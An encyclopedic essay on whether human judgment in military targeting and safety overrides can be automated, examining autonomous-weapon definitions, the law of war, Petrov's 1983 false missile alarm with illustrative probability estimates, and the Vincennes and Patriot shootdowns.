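# The limits of automating human judgment in military targeting and safety override

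## What it would mean to automate judgment

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack, when, and with which weapon. A safety override is the power to stop or reverse what another decision-maker, human or machine, is doing. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot uses one, and so does an officer who halts a missile battery. Armed forces automated parts of this work long ago. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then destroys it, dates from the early 1990s. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, choose and strike a target with no operator in contact, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Machines now match or beat people at many of the tasks involved in detecting, identifying and hitting targets. People often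 confuse this with the separate question of whether machines can also take over the judgment of the person who selects the target or holds the override.

### Precision and judgment

A weapon can be precise, meaning accurate in detecting, identifying and hitting a given kind of thing, and still kill people whom nobody may attack. Suppose two weapons each spot 99 of every 100 tanks that cross their path, and each hits what it aims at. One encounters a tank that is advancing and firing. The other encounters a tank that has stopped, and its crew is climbing out with their hands raised. Both weapons correctly identify a tank, and they are equally precise, but the second is about to kill a crew that is surrendering.

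The law on surrender has long been clear. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines soldiers as surrendering when they put up their hands, throw away their weapons or otherwise clearly express that they intend to stop fighting. From then on they are *hors de combat* (out of the fight). DCAF, a Geneva centre for security governance, notes that killing them is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court.

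Raised hands do not settle every case of surrender, though training a weapon to recognise them, if it is possible, would make it more precise. *Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* derives a three-stage test from state practice: whether the soldiers did something that clearly revealed an intention to stop fighting, whether the other side could reasonably be expected to discern that intention in the circumstances, and whether the soldiers submitted unconditionally to their captors. The second stage depends on details such as smoke, distance, and whether the man next to the one with raised hands is reaching for a rifle.

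A soldier may doubt whether to fire even when the law permits it. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) describes a combatant who looks as if he is about to surrender but has not, and so is still a lawful target. A human soldier might hold fire out of empathy, whereas a robotic soldier would follow its order and kill him. Moral judgment means deciding what one ought to do in a particular situation, including whether a rule should apply to it, so it covers both this case and the earlier one.

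In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre (2016) divides a person's part in an attack into three roles. As *essential operator*, the person does something without which the weapon would miss. As *moral agent*, the person weighs whether force is appropriate at all. As *fail-safe*, the person steps in when the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes.

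One incident from the air war over Kosovo illustrates all three roles. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E aircraft set out to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia with a weapon that a crew member steers through a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed the unmistakable outline of a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable radar. A satellite-guided bomb would have needed no steering, so the crew would not have been essential operators. They could still have acted as moral agents and fail-safes if they could see the target area and abort in time.

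Scharre expects machines to take over the operator's role in many tasks and often to do it better, but he writes that automating the other two roles "may be far harder". Many of the arguments people build on this claim are less cautious.

### Weapons, people and loops

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This wording follows a 2012 US Defense Department directive; DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the text of the latest revision. International forums have not agreed on a definition, as the Congressional Research Service notes, though many governments and organisations use one close to this. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that the user cannot determine in advance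 who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where, because sensor readings that fit a general target profile trigger the strike. A commander who sends out a tank-hunting weapon of this kind knows that it will attack tanks, but not which ones or who will be standing beside them.

A weapon's appearance does not determine whether it is autonomous. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if the pilot makes every targeting decision, and an autonomous weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence, as Anews explains. A *decision-support system*, by contrast, is software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions, while a person formally decides.

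Specialists describe a person's role by its place in a decision loop. A person is *in the loop* if they must approve each action, *on the loop* if they supervise and can stop it, and *out of the loop* if no person can intervene in time. The role can change while the hardware stays the same. Many warships carry rapid-firing guns to defend against incoming missiles. Horowitz writes that an operator normally picks the threats and fires, but when too many arrive at once, the operator can switch on an automatic mode in which the computer does both, and can still stop it. Policy can also keep a person in the loop when the machine could act alone. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in an interview cited by Just Security that an operator must still make the final call on each attack.

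The terms for human control can mislead. The American definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that a supervisor can override, yet the Congressional Research Service treats that definition as equivalent to "human out of the loop". *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, discusses a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its area. A commander can turn the gun off, but according to the entry this does not put the commander on the loop, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself and a human monitors and reacts much more slowly.

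The *fail-safe role* is the position of the person or device meant to prevent disaster when the rest of a system goes wrong. An *override* doesn't guarantee that anyone fills this role, because the person holding the switch may be too slow. A device can also fill it, such as one that drops a nuclear reactor's control rods when a reading goes out of range.

### Three rules of attack

Three rules in the law of war govern any attack, whoever or whatever carries it out.

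The rule of *distinction* permits attacks only on military targets. A gunner may fire at an army truck carrying shells but not at the civilian bus behind it. The rule also protects fighters who have left the fight, and the ICRC (2026) warned in August that autonomous weapons built for use against people risk striking wounded, sick or surrendering combatants.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military gain. Suppose a lone sniper is firing from an apartment block. He is a lawful target, but an air force that flattens the block and kills forty residents to get him has almost certainly broken the rule. If the basement held the enemy's main command post, the answer might differ, and no treaty sets the number of civilian deaths that destroying it would justify.

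*Precautions* means taking all feasible care to spare civilians. A commander who can bomb a weapons factory at noon or at midnight, with the same military result, should choose midnight, when the workers are at home.

Of the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, distinction looks most like a recognition task, so better sensors should help most there. Proportionality requires comparing expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage, which have no common unit. Precautions depend on alternatives, and a planner has to think of an option, such as attacking at midnight when fewer civilians may be nearby, before choosing it.

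### What "cannot" means

Opponents of automation claim that machines cannot make moral judgments, bear legal responsibility, or respond well to situations nobody planned for. In each case, "cannot" may mean that no machine does this yet or that no machine ever could. Opponents also often shift from saying that machines cannot do these things to saying that they never should.

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, assumes for the sake of argument that an autonomous weapon can reliably tell combatants from civilians, then examines what remains of the case against it. This separates objections to present technology from objections that still apply, whose proponents must explain what is wrong with a weapon that makes no mistakes.

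The claim that machines cannot yet make moral judgments describes their current performance. In 2022, Leveringhaus accepted that machine vision could very reliably distinguish people from objects, but denied that it could tell whether a given person was a legitimate target. He added that it was hard to see how a machine ever could, which moves towards the claim that machines never will and needs a separate argument. One such argument is that judgment depends on caring about the people involved, and that a machine cares about nothing. Much of the dispute is about whether good decisions require caring or only usually come with it in humans.

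The "never should" claim does not depend on what engineers may achieve. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026), and people do not usually propose relaxing a moral prohibition of that kind when error rates fall. Leveringhaus defends a weaker claim. He argues that human agency includes the ability to refuse an order, and that a weapon with no person in the loop removes the last chance to revise a decision to kill. He considers this a real loss, but one that could be worth accepting if such weapons saved enough lives.

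Better sensors do not make a weapon legally responsible for its actions. "An autonomous weapon is no more a legal agent than an M16 rifle is," Scharre said in a lecture, according to Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*. Serious crimes generally require a guilty mind, and *Warfare* describes the worry that a machine's actions lack one. Still, it is a strong claim that a machine could never be responsible. The same entry discusses a hypothetical machine with something like moral agency, able to debate the merits of its own actions, and raises the question of why anyone else should then answer for them. According to the entry, no such machine exists, so for now the human who chose to use the weapon may be the better candidate for blame.

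The "should not" version would hold even if a legislature declared weapons liable, since a commander could then blame the machine. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers the most pressing ethical risk to be that commanders will let these systems become a pretext for giving up their own responsibility. A related worry is the *responsibility gap*, where someone should answer for a harm but no person can fairly be held responsible.

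The usual argument for keeping human judgment in unforeseen events starts from testing. Defense One (2015) observed that testers can harden a system only against known risks, and an enemy will look for the others. Scharre calls autonomous systems brittle and says that one facing the Soviet missile alarm of 1983 would have done "whatever it was programmed to do." That describes software that follows written rules better than software that learns from data, which produces some response, good or bad, to situations nobody listed. People aren't trained for every surprise either, so the argument has to be that they improvise better than machines, which could change.

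Scharre pointed to chess, where a human and a computer playing together beat either alone. He conceded in a note that the human already added nothing in very fast games and might introduce errors, and he expected the same to become true of slower games as computers improved. This makes it hard to defend the claim that human judgment about surprises in general can never be automated.

A better reason for caution is the size of the possible failure. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. Investigators still dispute the cause, but automated trading at least made the fall worse. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices plunge. Scharre notes that war has no arbiter who can call a halt, and that an autonomous weapon that began attacking its own side might continue until it ran out of ammunition. He therefore wants a human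 in the fail-safe role. But the circuit breaker is automatic. It works because pausing trading is fairly safe, whereas switching off an air defence is not when the missiles may be real. How well a machine can perform a safety override therefore depends partly on whether stopping is safe.

### The main objections

Defenders of automation have replies to all of this.

- People judge worse: human soldiers, as Horowitz notes, kill unnecessarily out of rage and revenge and through errors of fatigue.
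- Judgment can be learned from data, as people learn much of theirs from examples.
- Other weapons also kill without judgment, and Leveringhaus compares the autonomous weapon's choice among enemy soldiers with a mortar shell that kills whoever happens to be near.
- The law can assign responsibility, for instance by holding commanders to account for what their machines do, as they already answer for their units.
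- Human approval is often nominal already, so that insisting on it may protect a signature more than a decision.
- And an enemy will not wait: many people believe, according to C4ISRNET (2023), that supervised systems are bound to be slower than an adversary's unsupervised ones.

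## The false missile alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a Soviet bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The officer in command, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. Popular accounts often misstate details that determine how well the case supports Scharre's argument for using a human as a fail-safe.

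### What the satellites reported

The alarm came from Oko ("eye"), a network of satellites that watched for American land-based missiles just after launch. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which left leaders perhaps 15 minutes to act. The satellites were meant to give them about 30, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

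Each satellite carried a telescope with an infrared sensor that detected the hot exhaust of a rising missile. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that the sensor could detect exhaust against black space but not against the Earth's surface. The satellites therefore viewed the American missile fields from the side, at a grazing angle. Each satellite could see the fields this way for only about six hours a day, so constant coverage required at least four satellites. The network had places for nine.

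Oko was unreliable. Of the first 13 satellites, which the Soviet Union launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a charge that blew it up if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 had destroyed themselves this way by the time engineers removed the charges in 1983. The military put the network into service in 1982 even though it was not fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

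On the night of the alarm, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was monitoring the United States. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from the satellite to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, extended into space, would have reached the sun when the siren sounded. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one sensor. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight like mirrors, sending the sensor a beam bright enough to be mistaken for missile exhaust. The designers had chosen the grazing viewing angle partly to keep out background sunlight, but on this occasion it let in far more. As other clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor, the number of reported launches rose from one to five.

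Forden and colleagues call the role of clouds a guess. That guess fits the later explanation Podvig reports, that the false alarm occurred because the software could not properly handle reflections of the sun.

### What Petrov did and why

Petrov was a software engineer as well as an officer. He was deputy head of the department that maintained Oko's algorithms, and he worked regular shifts in the control room to keep up with how the system behaved.

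Accounts of Petrov's orders differ. Forden and colleagues write that his centre had to validate satellite warnings before forwarding them to the main early-warning command, which would make rejecting a false one part of his job. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), his job was to register launches and report them, and he breached his instructions because the protocol told him to base his decision on the computer readouts alone. In both accounts, he had no power to launch anything.

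Petrov told the BBC that the siren howled, a red screen showed the word "launch", and the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". A minute later the system reported a second missile, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". He sat frozen for a few seconds. Eventually he phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. About 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded, he knew he had been right.

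By his own account, Petrov made a report that contradicted the computer, though many retellings say he kept the alarm to himself, and even Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action". The alarm itself probably reached his superiors anyway, because the computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, as Podvig explains in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), on the site Russian strategic nuclear forces.

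Over the years, Petrov gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He had been trained to expect a massive American attack, and the system had reported only five missiles. The alert had also passed 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all under those conditions. Operators watching the missile fields by other means told him they had seen nothing. The BBC calls them satellite radar operators, but they may have been using the small wide-angle telescopes that, according to Podvig, gave crews an auxiliary view.

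He also mentioned that the ground radars had not confirmed a launch, but this was weak evidence of a false alarm. WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) says he decided after five minutes, and by the timings in Forden and colleagues, radar could not have seen a real missile until about 15 minutes after launch. At five minutes, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not an attack was under way.

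His motives are in dispute too. WGBH quotes him as resolving not to be the cause of World War III. In an Associated Press interview, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he rejected a similar line in a film about him, saying he had no time for such thoughts: "I had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was." On that account he was judging evidence, and the case is a weaker example of conscience than its admirers suppose.

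Petrov's superiors did not reward him, and he was reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook. He believed the investigators wanted to blame human error for the faults of hardware that the military had rushed into service.

### How close a launch came

Podvig argues in a 2022 article that Soviet leaders would not have fired on the strength of a satellite alarm, contrary to what the claim that Petrov saved the world assumes. He writes that the Soviet Union had organised its forces to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate with whatever survived. A warning could at most have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary command, which made the forces able to retaliate. The forces would have launched nothing until sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig is also certain that one of the three command centres above Petrov's would have recognised the alarm as false.

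Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on nuclear forces, also plays down the danger, but for a slightly different reason. He told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for data from the radars. But Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, believed that leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated, and the BBC calls a retaliatory strike "almost certain".

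Podvig's case is more convincing than the popular version because he describes the steps between an alarm and a launch, which the popular version skips. But he argues from Soviet plans, which are imperfect evidence of what frightened people would have done. Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, had earlier called the launch arrangements of the time unclear. Earlier in September 1983, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner they suspected of spying. A confirmed alarm might have put nuclear forces on higher alert even if it did not lead to a launch.

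### The chance that the alarm was real

How much anyone should believe an alarm like this depends on three numbers: how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded (the *prior*), how often the system detects a real attack, and how often it raises an alarm when there is no attack. Nobody knows these numbers for 1983, so the ones below are illustrative.

Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, the system detects 95% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on 1 in every 1,000 days without one. Over 100 million days, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 950 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms. About 950 of the 101,000 alarms, or 0.9%, would therefore be real.

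If the prior probability of an attack were instead 1 in 1,000, perhaps because relations had collapsed, the same 100 million days would contain 100,000 attacks, and the system would catch 95,000 of them. The same equipment would still produce about 100,000 false alarms, so an alarm would be real about 49% of the time.

Petrov later put his own odds at 50-50. He was describing a feeling decades afterwards, so a prior of 1 in 1,000 should not be inferred from that figure. At 50-50, an officer cannot decide what to report from the evidence alone. If *p* is the chance that the attack is real, he should call the alarm false when *p* times the harm of missing an attack is less than (1 − *p*) times the harm of confirming a false alarm. At 50-50, that means calling it false if confirming a false alarm would be worse than missing an attack. If, as Podvig says, the Soviet Union could retaliate after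 being hit, a missed warning would have been terrible but would not have prevented a response. A machine can apply this formula only after someone has decided how much harm to assign to each mistake.

### Where the prior came from

Petrov's prior beliefs came from outside the satellite data. He had learned in training how the Americans would begin a war, and he knew as an engineer how far to trust the software. This raises the question of whether a machine could have supplied the same beliefs.

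It could have supplied some of it. The simplest approach is to count the days without an attack. By September 1983, about 14,000 days had passed since the United States first used nuclear weapons, with no nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. A standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened (add one to the number of occurrences and two to the number of trials, then divide) gives about 1 in 14,000 per day. With the other numbers unchanged, about 6% of alarms would be real.

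The past may be a poor guide to a tense month, so a careful designer would want to add current intelligence. In 1983 that could have made the machine worse. From 1981, the KGB's "main objective" was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov, published by the National Security Archive (2018). By 1983 senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, that the West would strike first under cover of a NATO exercise. An agency under orders not to miss an attack will tend to find signs of one. Software that took its prior from the KGB's reports would have been more likely to treat the alarm as real, and so might an officer who shared the KGB's fears.

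Petrov's point about five missiles would have been easier to program. Suppose, again for illustration, that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few launches, while half of all false alarms would look like that. This divides the odds of a real attack by 50, so the 49% probability falls to about 2%. A programmer could write this rule in one line of code, but an enemy who learned of it could open with five missiles so that the system would treat the attack as a probable false alarm.

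His distrust of the system is harder to write down. If the software treated the five reported launches as independent evidence, each would multiply the odds of an attack by 950. Even with a prior of 1 in 100,000, the five together would put the odds at more than 7 billion to one in favour of an attack. But the five reports shared a single cause, the angle of the sun, so together they were only slightly stronger evidence than one. The change on the display from "launch" to "missile strike" suggests that the software did treat more detections as stronger evidence.

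Engineers could have guarded against this too, by allowing for a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of a fault that makes the system report any number of launches at once. Five reports would then be about as strong evidence as one, and the estimated chance of a real attack would fall back to around 1%. The engineers could have done this without foreseeing the clouds, which Petrov didn't know about either, by assuming only that something unforeseen could corrupt every sensor reading together.

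Software that learns from data might pick up such caution without anyone programming it in. But people don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they can't be certain that its assessment is correct, as Russian strategic nuclear forces' *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out. A later section covers experiments on how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises.

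### Whether a fixed rule would have worked

The obvious alternative to relying on the judgment of someone like Petrov is a rule that no attack is confirmed until ground radars also detect it. Radar and infrared sensors work on different physical principles, so sunlight on a cloud cannot cause a false alarm in both. The table below is based on the assumptions that the radars have the same illustrative error rates as the satellites, that the two systems fail independently, and that enough time has passed for a real missile to come into the radars' view.

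| Prior chance of attack that day | Satellite alarm alone | Alarm, but radars see nothing | Alarm, and radars confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 0.05% | 90% |
| 1 in 14,000 | 6% | 0.3% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 5% | 99.9% |

With satellite data alone, the estimated probability of an attack depends almost entirely on the prior. Once the radars have had time to detect missiles and have found none, an attack is unlikely even for someone who initially feared one. The rule would have reached Petrov's conclusion that night whoever was on shift. Petrov thought his colleagues, professional soldiers without his civilian education, would have reported the alarm as real. If so, the rule would have been safer than most of the people available to do his job. It might also have protected them from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

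Dvorkin's account implies that Soviet leaders already followed something like this rule. But Podvig (1994) writes that the Soviet Union never completed its radar network and so could not apply the principle strictly, which made the satellites more important. Russia could face the same problem again. A December 2025 post on the blog *Russian strategic nuclear forces* described the satellite part of the country's warning system as "not in good shape". When one set of sensors fails, a rule that requires both also blocks confirmation of a real attack, and someone must decide whether to suspend the rule.

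The rule also uses up about half of the 30 minutes of warning that satellites were meant to provide, because it requires waiting for radar. This delay is less of a problem for a country that plans to retaliate after absorbing an attack than for one that plans to fire before the enemy's missiles land.

After 1983 the Soviet Union relied on better equipment to prevent a repeat. From 1984 it kept a satellite over the Atlantic that viewed the missile fields from a second angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections, and it later changed the hardware and software to filter reflections out. Engineers understood the failure by the time they made these changes. The best argument for having had Petrov there is that he dealt with it before anyone understood it. His case supports keeping a person in place to guard against failures the designers did not anticipate, but it does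 not show whether most people in his position would have made the same decision.

### The overrides people remember

Petrov is famous because the alarm was serious and he was right about it. False alarms "happened all the time", as Podvig notes, and the crews who dismissed the others did not become famous. More importantly, no nuclear attack ever came, so dismissing an alarm was always the right answer. A machine that always printed "false alarm" would have had a perfect record for the whole Cold War. The officers' record therefore can't show that they were good at telling real attacks from false alarms.

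Vasily Arkhipov's case has a similar weakness. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. According to a crew member's later account, the captain ordered his men to ready a nuclear torpedo, and Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped talk him out of using it. How close the captain came to firing remains disputed. The danger came from a human decision, so the story supports having a second person who can say no. A lock that needed a code from Moscow might also have prevented a launch, without relying on Arkhipov being aboard.

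In the Norwegian case, the radars raised the alarm on 25 January 1995, when they detected a rocket rising from an island off Norway's northwest coast. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but it looked like a missile from an American submarine. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin and ended when the rocket turned out to be heading away from Russia. Forden and colleagues count this among the false alarms that nearly set off a nuclear war.

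Oko was close to full strength by then, and a chart in Podvig shows its satellites covering the American missile fields when the rocket went up. The satellites could have shown that no large land-based attack was under way, but they could not have ruled out a single missile from a submarine, because their designers had deliberately left sea launches out of the system's task. People therefore still had to judge whether one missile by itself made sense as an attack, much as Petrov had with five.

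### Perimeter and the pledges

Perimeter, which the Soviet Union brought into service in the mid-1980s, divided the launch decision between sensors and people. In most accounts from former Soviet officers and designers, the system was more limited than many Western writers suggest when they call it the "dead hand" and describe it as a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself.

In a crisis, the leadership would first switch the system on. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, tremors and radiation, and the system would check its link to the General Staff. If it found explosions and no working link, authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. People would therefore decide both whether to activate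 the system and whether to fire the rockets, though accounts differ on how much freedom the crew had to refuse.

Sunlight on clouds could not have satisfied these conditions. Perimeter's automation may even have given leaders more time to judge an uncertain alarm, because those who trusted the system to retaliate after their deaths had less reason to act immediately. However, it could also have left the final decision to a few officers underground who had no contact with their superiors.

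Several nuclear states have since promised to keep nuclear decisions under human control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later the US Congress said in its annual defence act that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Russia was not a party to the 2022 pledge or the 2024 agreement.

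The American-Chinese statement was short, included no means of checking compliance, and covered only the decision to use the weapons. The Soviet Union of 1983 would have satisfied it, since human leaders held the power to launch throughout. The failure occurred earlier, in the information on its way to them. Of these commitments, only the 2022 pledge clearly covers Petrov's work, because it includes the word "informing".

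## Air-defence shootdowns in 1988 and 2003

Petrov rejected a false warning from a machine. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an airliner even though the ship's computers held data consistent with an airliner. In 2003 American crews of the Patriot air-defence system accepted their computers' classification of two friendly aircraft as missiles and shot both down. The three shootdowns killed 293 people.

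### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with civilian airlines. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links a long-range radar to computers and displays, kept a recording. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led, compares that recording with the crew's testimony.

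| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude Aegis recorded (feet) | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | Reported a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | about 7,000 | Told headquarters the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | The captain held fire |
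| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Began, soon afterwards, to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 12 | 12,370 | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hit |

The crew first misidentified the aircraft. The Airbus's transponder, which answered radio challenges with a code, sent a civilian one throughout. The ship's identification supervisor briefly saw a military code that Iranian F-14s had used, probably from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. His equipment received replies from a set distance, and he had left it pointing at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew towards the ship. He announced a possible F-14, a colleague put that label on the large screen, and most of the crew stopped asking what the aircraft was. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers,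 raised a hand to show he had heard.

The second mistake concerned altitude. The large screens Rogers was watching showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time, so someone had to read that off a small display on a console. A petty officer whose console showed the aircraft climbing reported over the internal circuit that it was descending, eventually shouting the reports.

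The investigators never fully explained this. He may have read out the shrinking distance and been misheard, or mixed up the two numbers. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously misinterpret new information to fit their expectations. A man convinced that an F-14 was attacking would expect it to dive.

Nobody caught the error. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but did not look at it. He told the investigators that he "came to the realization that data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he trusted. Some of the crew later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The investigation traced one of those memories to the Airbus's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the plane was falling into the sea.

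The software may have contributed too. Nearby ships shared radar tracks over a data link, and when the frigate USS Sides reported the Airbus as track 4131, the Vincennes's computer adopted that number and dropped its own, 4474. About three minutes later, a British ship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who called up the old number would then have seen the wrong aircraft, and one operator did so for five seconds. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the crew later reported for their "F-14", while the Airbus was flying at about 380. This may be a coincidence. The investigators ruled out a different mix-up, in which two aircraft shared the number 4131. *Machine Failing* (2024), which uses the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns as cases, argues that flaws in how armed forces develop and buy software contribute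 to such accidents.

The crew of the Sides, 18 miles away, did better. Two of them judged the track to be a civilian flight. Their captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and decided that the aircraft was no threat. He reasoned that it would not pass close to his ship, that F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships, that it was emitting no military radar signals, and that earlier flights had been harmless. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for him and he was not in a gunfight. Still, he reached the right answer from ordinary radar data while allowing that the aircraft might be an F-14.

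### Whether Aegis would have held fire

Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied solely on the data from his combat system, he "might not have engaged". Defenders of automation could cite this as evidence that the ship would have been safer without its crew. The senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's findings disagreed about how much the false reports had mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. He wrote that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack, and that an attacker could transmit a civilian code to disguise itself.

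Aegis could not have decided by itself when to fire, because it did not identify types of aircraft. Someone would have had to give it a rule, and the rules in force that day favoured firing. American ships in the Gulf were under guidance to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as an assumed enemy. This one had come from a partly military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and had ignored repeated warnings. Rogers had told headquarters that he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited because he had no radar emissions to confirm a fighter. A computer following his announced plan would have shot down the airliner and killed its passengers more than a minute earlier.

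A different rule, such as never firing on a climbing aircraft that sends a civilian code, would have saved the airliner, but Iran could have used that rule to disguise an attack. The choice of rule depends on who should bear the burden of proof, which fell on the airliner on 3 July. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that Crowe told reporters Rogers "never received the clear evidence" he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. A person or machine that requires such evidence will shoot down airliners that fail to answer.

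Rogers also had little time. He first heard of a possible threat about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats. Crist estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide. Crowe proposed a more modest use of automation, a sign on the large screen showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Rogers would still have made the decision, but he would not have had to rely on shouted reports for that information.

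### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based radar and missile system that the US Army introduced in the 1980s to defend against aircraft and later adapted to stop ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode the operator is in the loop, because the system cannot fire until a person authorises the shot. Switching to automatic mode puts the operator on the loop, and the system then fires unless a person stops it.

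In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, recounts how the Army came to rely on the system's automatic mode. An engineer at the manufacturer told him that the mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated in lower and far busier skies, where the computer was more likely to misidentify what it detected. Early studies found the mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for people to control each step. The apparent success made the Army complacent. Hawley urged caution in 1992, without success.

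Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. Programmers had based the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile on models used worldwide rather than those Iraq might have, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's transponder had failed without warning its crew, probably because it lost power. The battery also lacked one set of the codes used to recognise friendly aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on the way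 from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of other air traffic. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Accounts of the firing mode differ slightly. The British summary says the crew "launched the missile", which suggests that a person gave the command, but Hawley blames both shootdowns on the habit of running Patriot in automatic mode. The summary also calls the battery "autonomous", meaning that it was operating without direct links to its headquarters.

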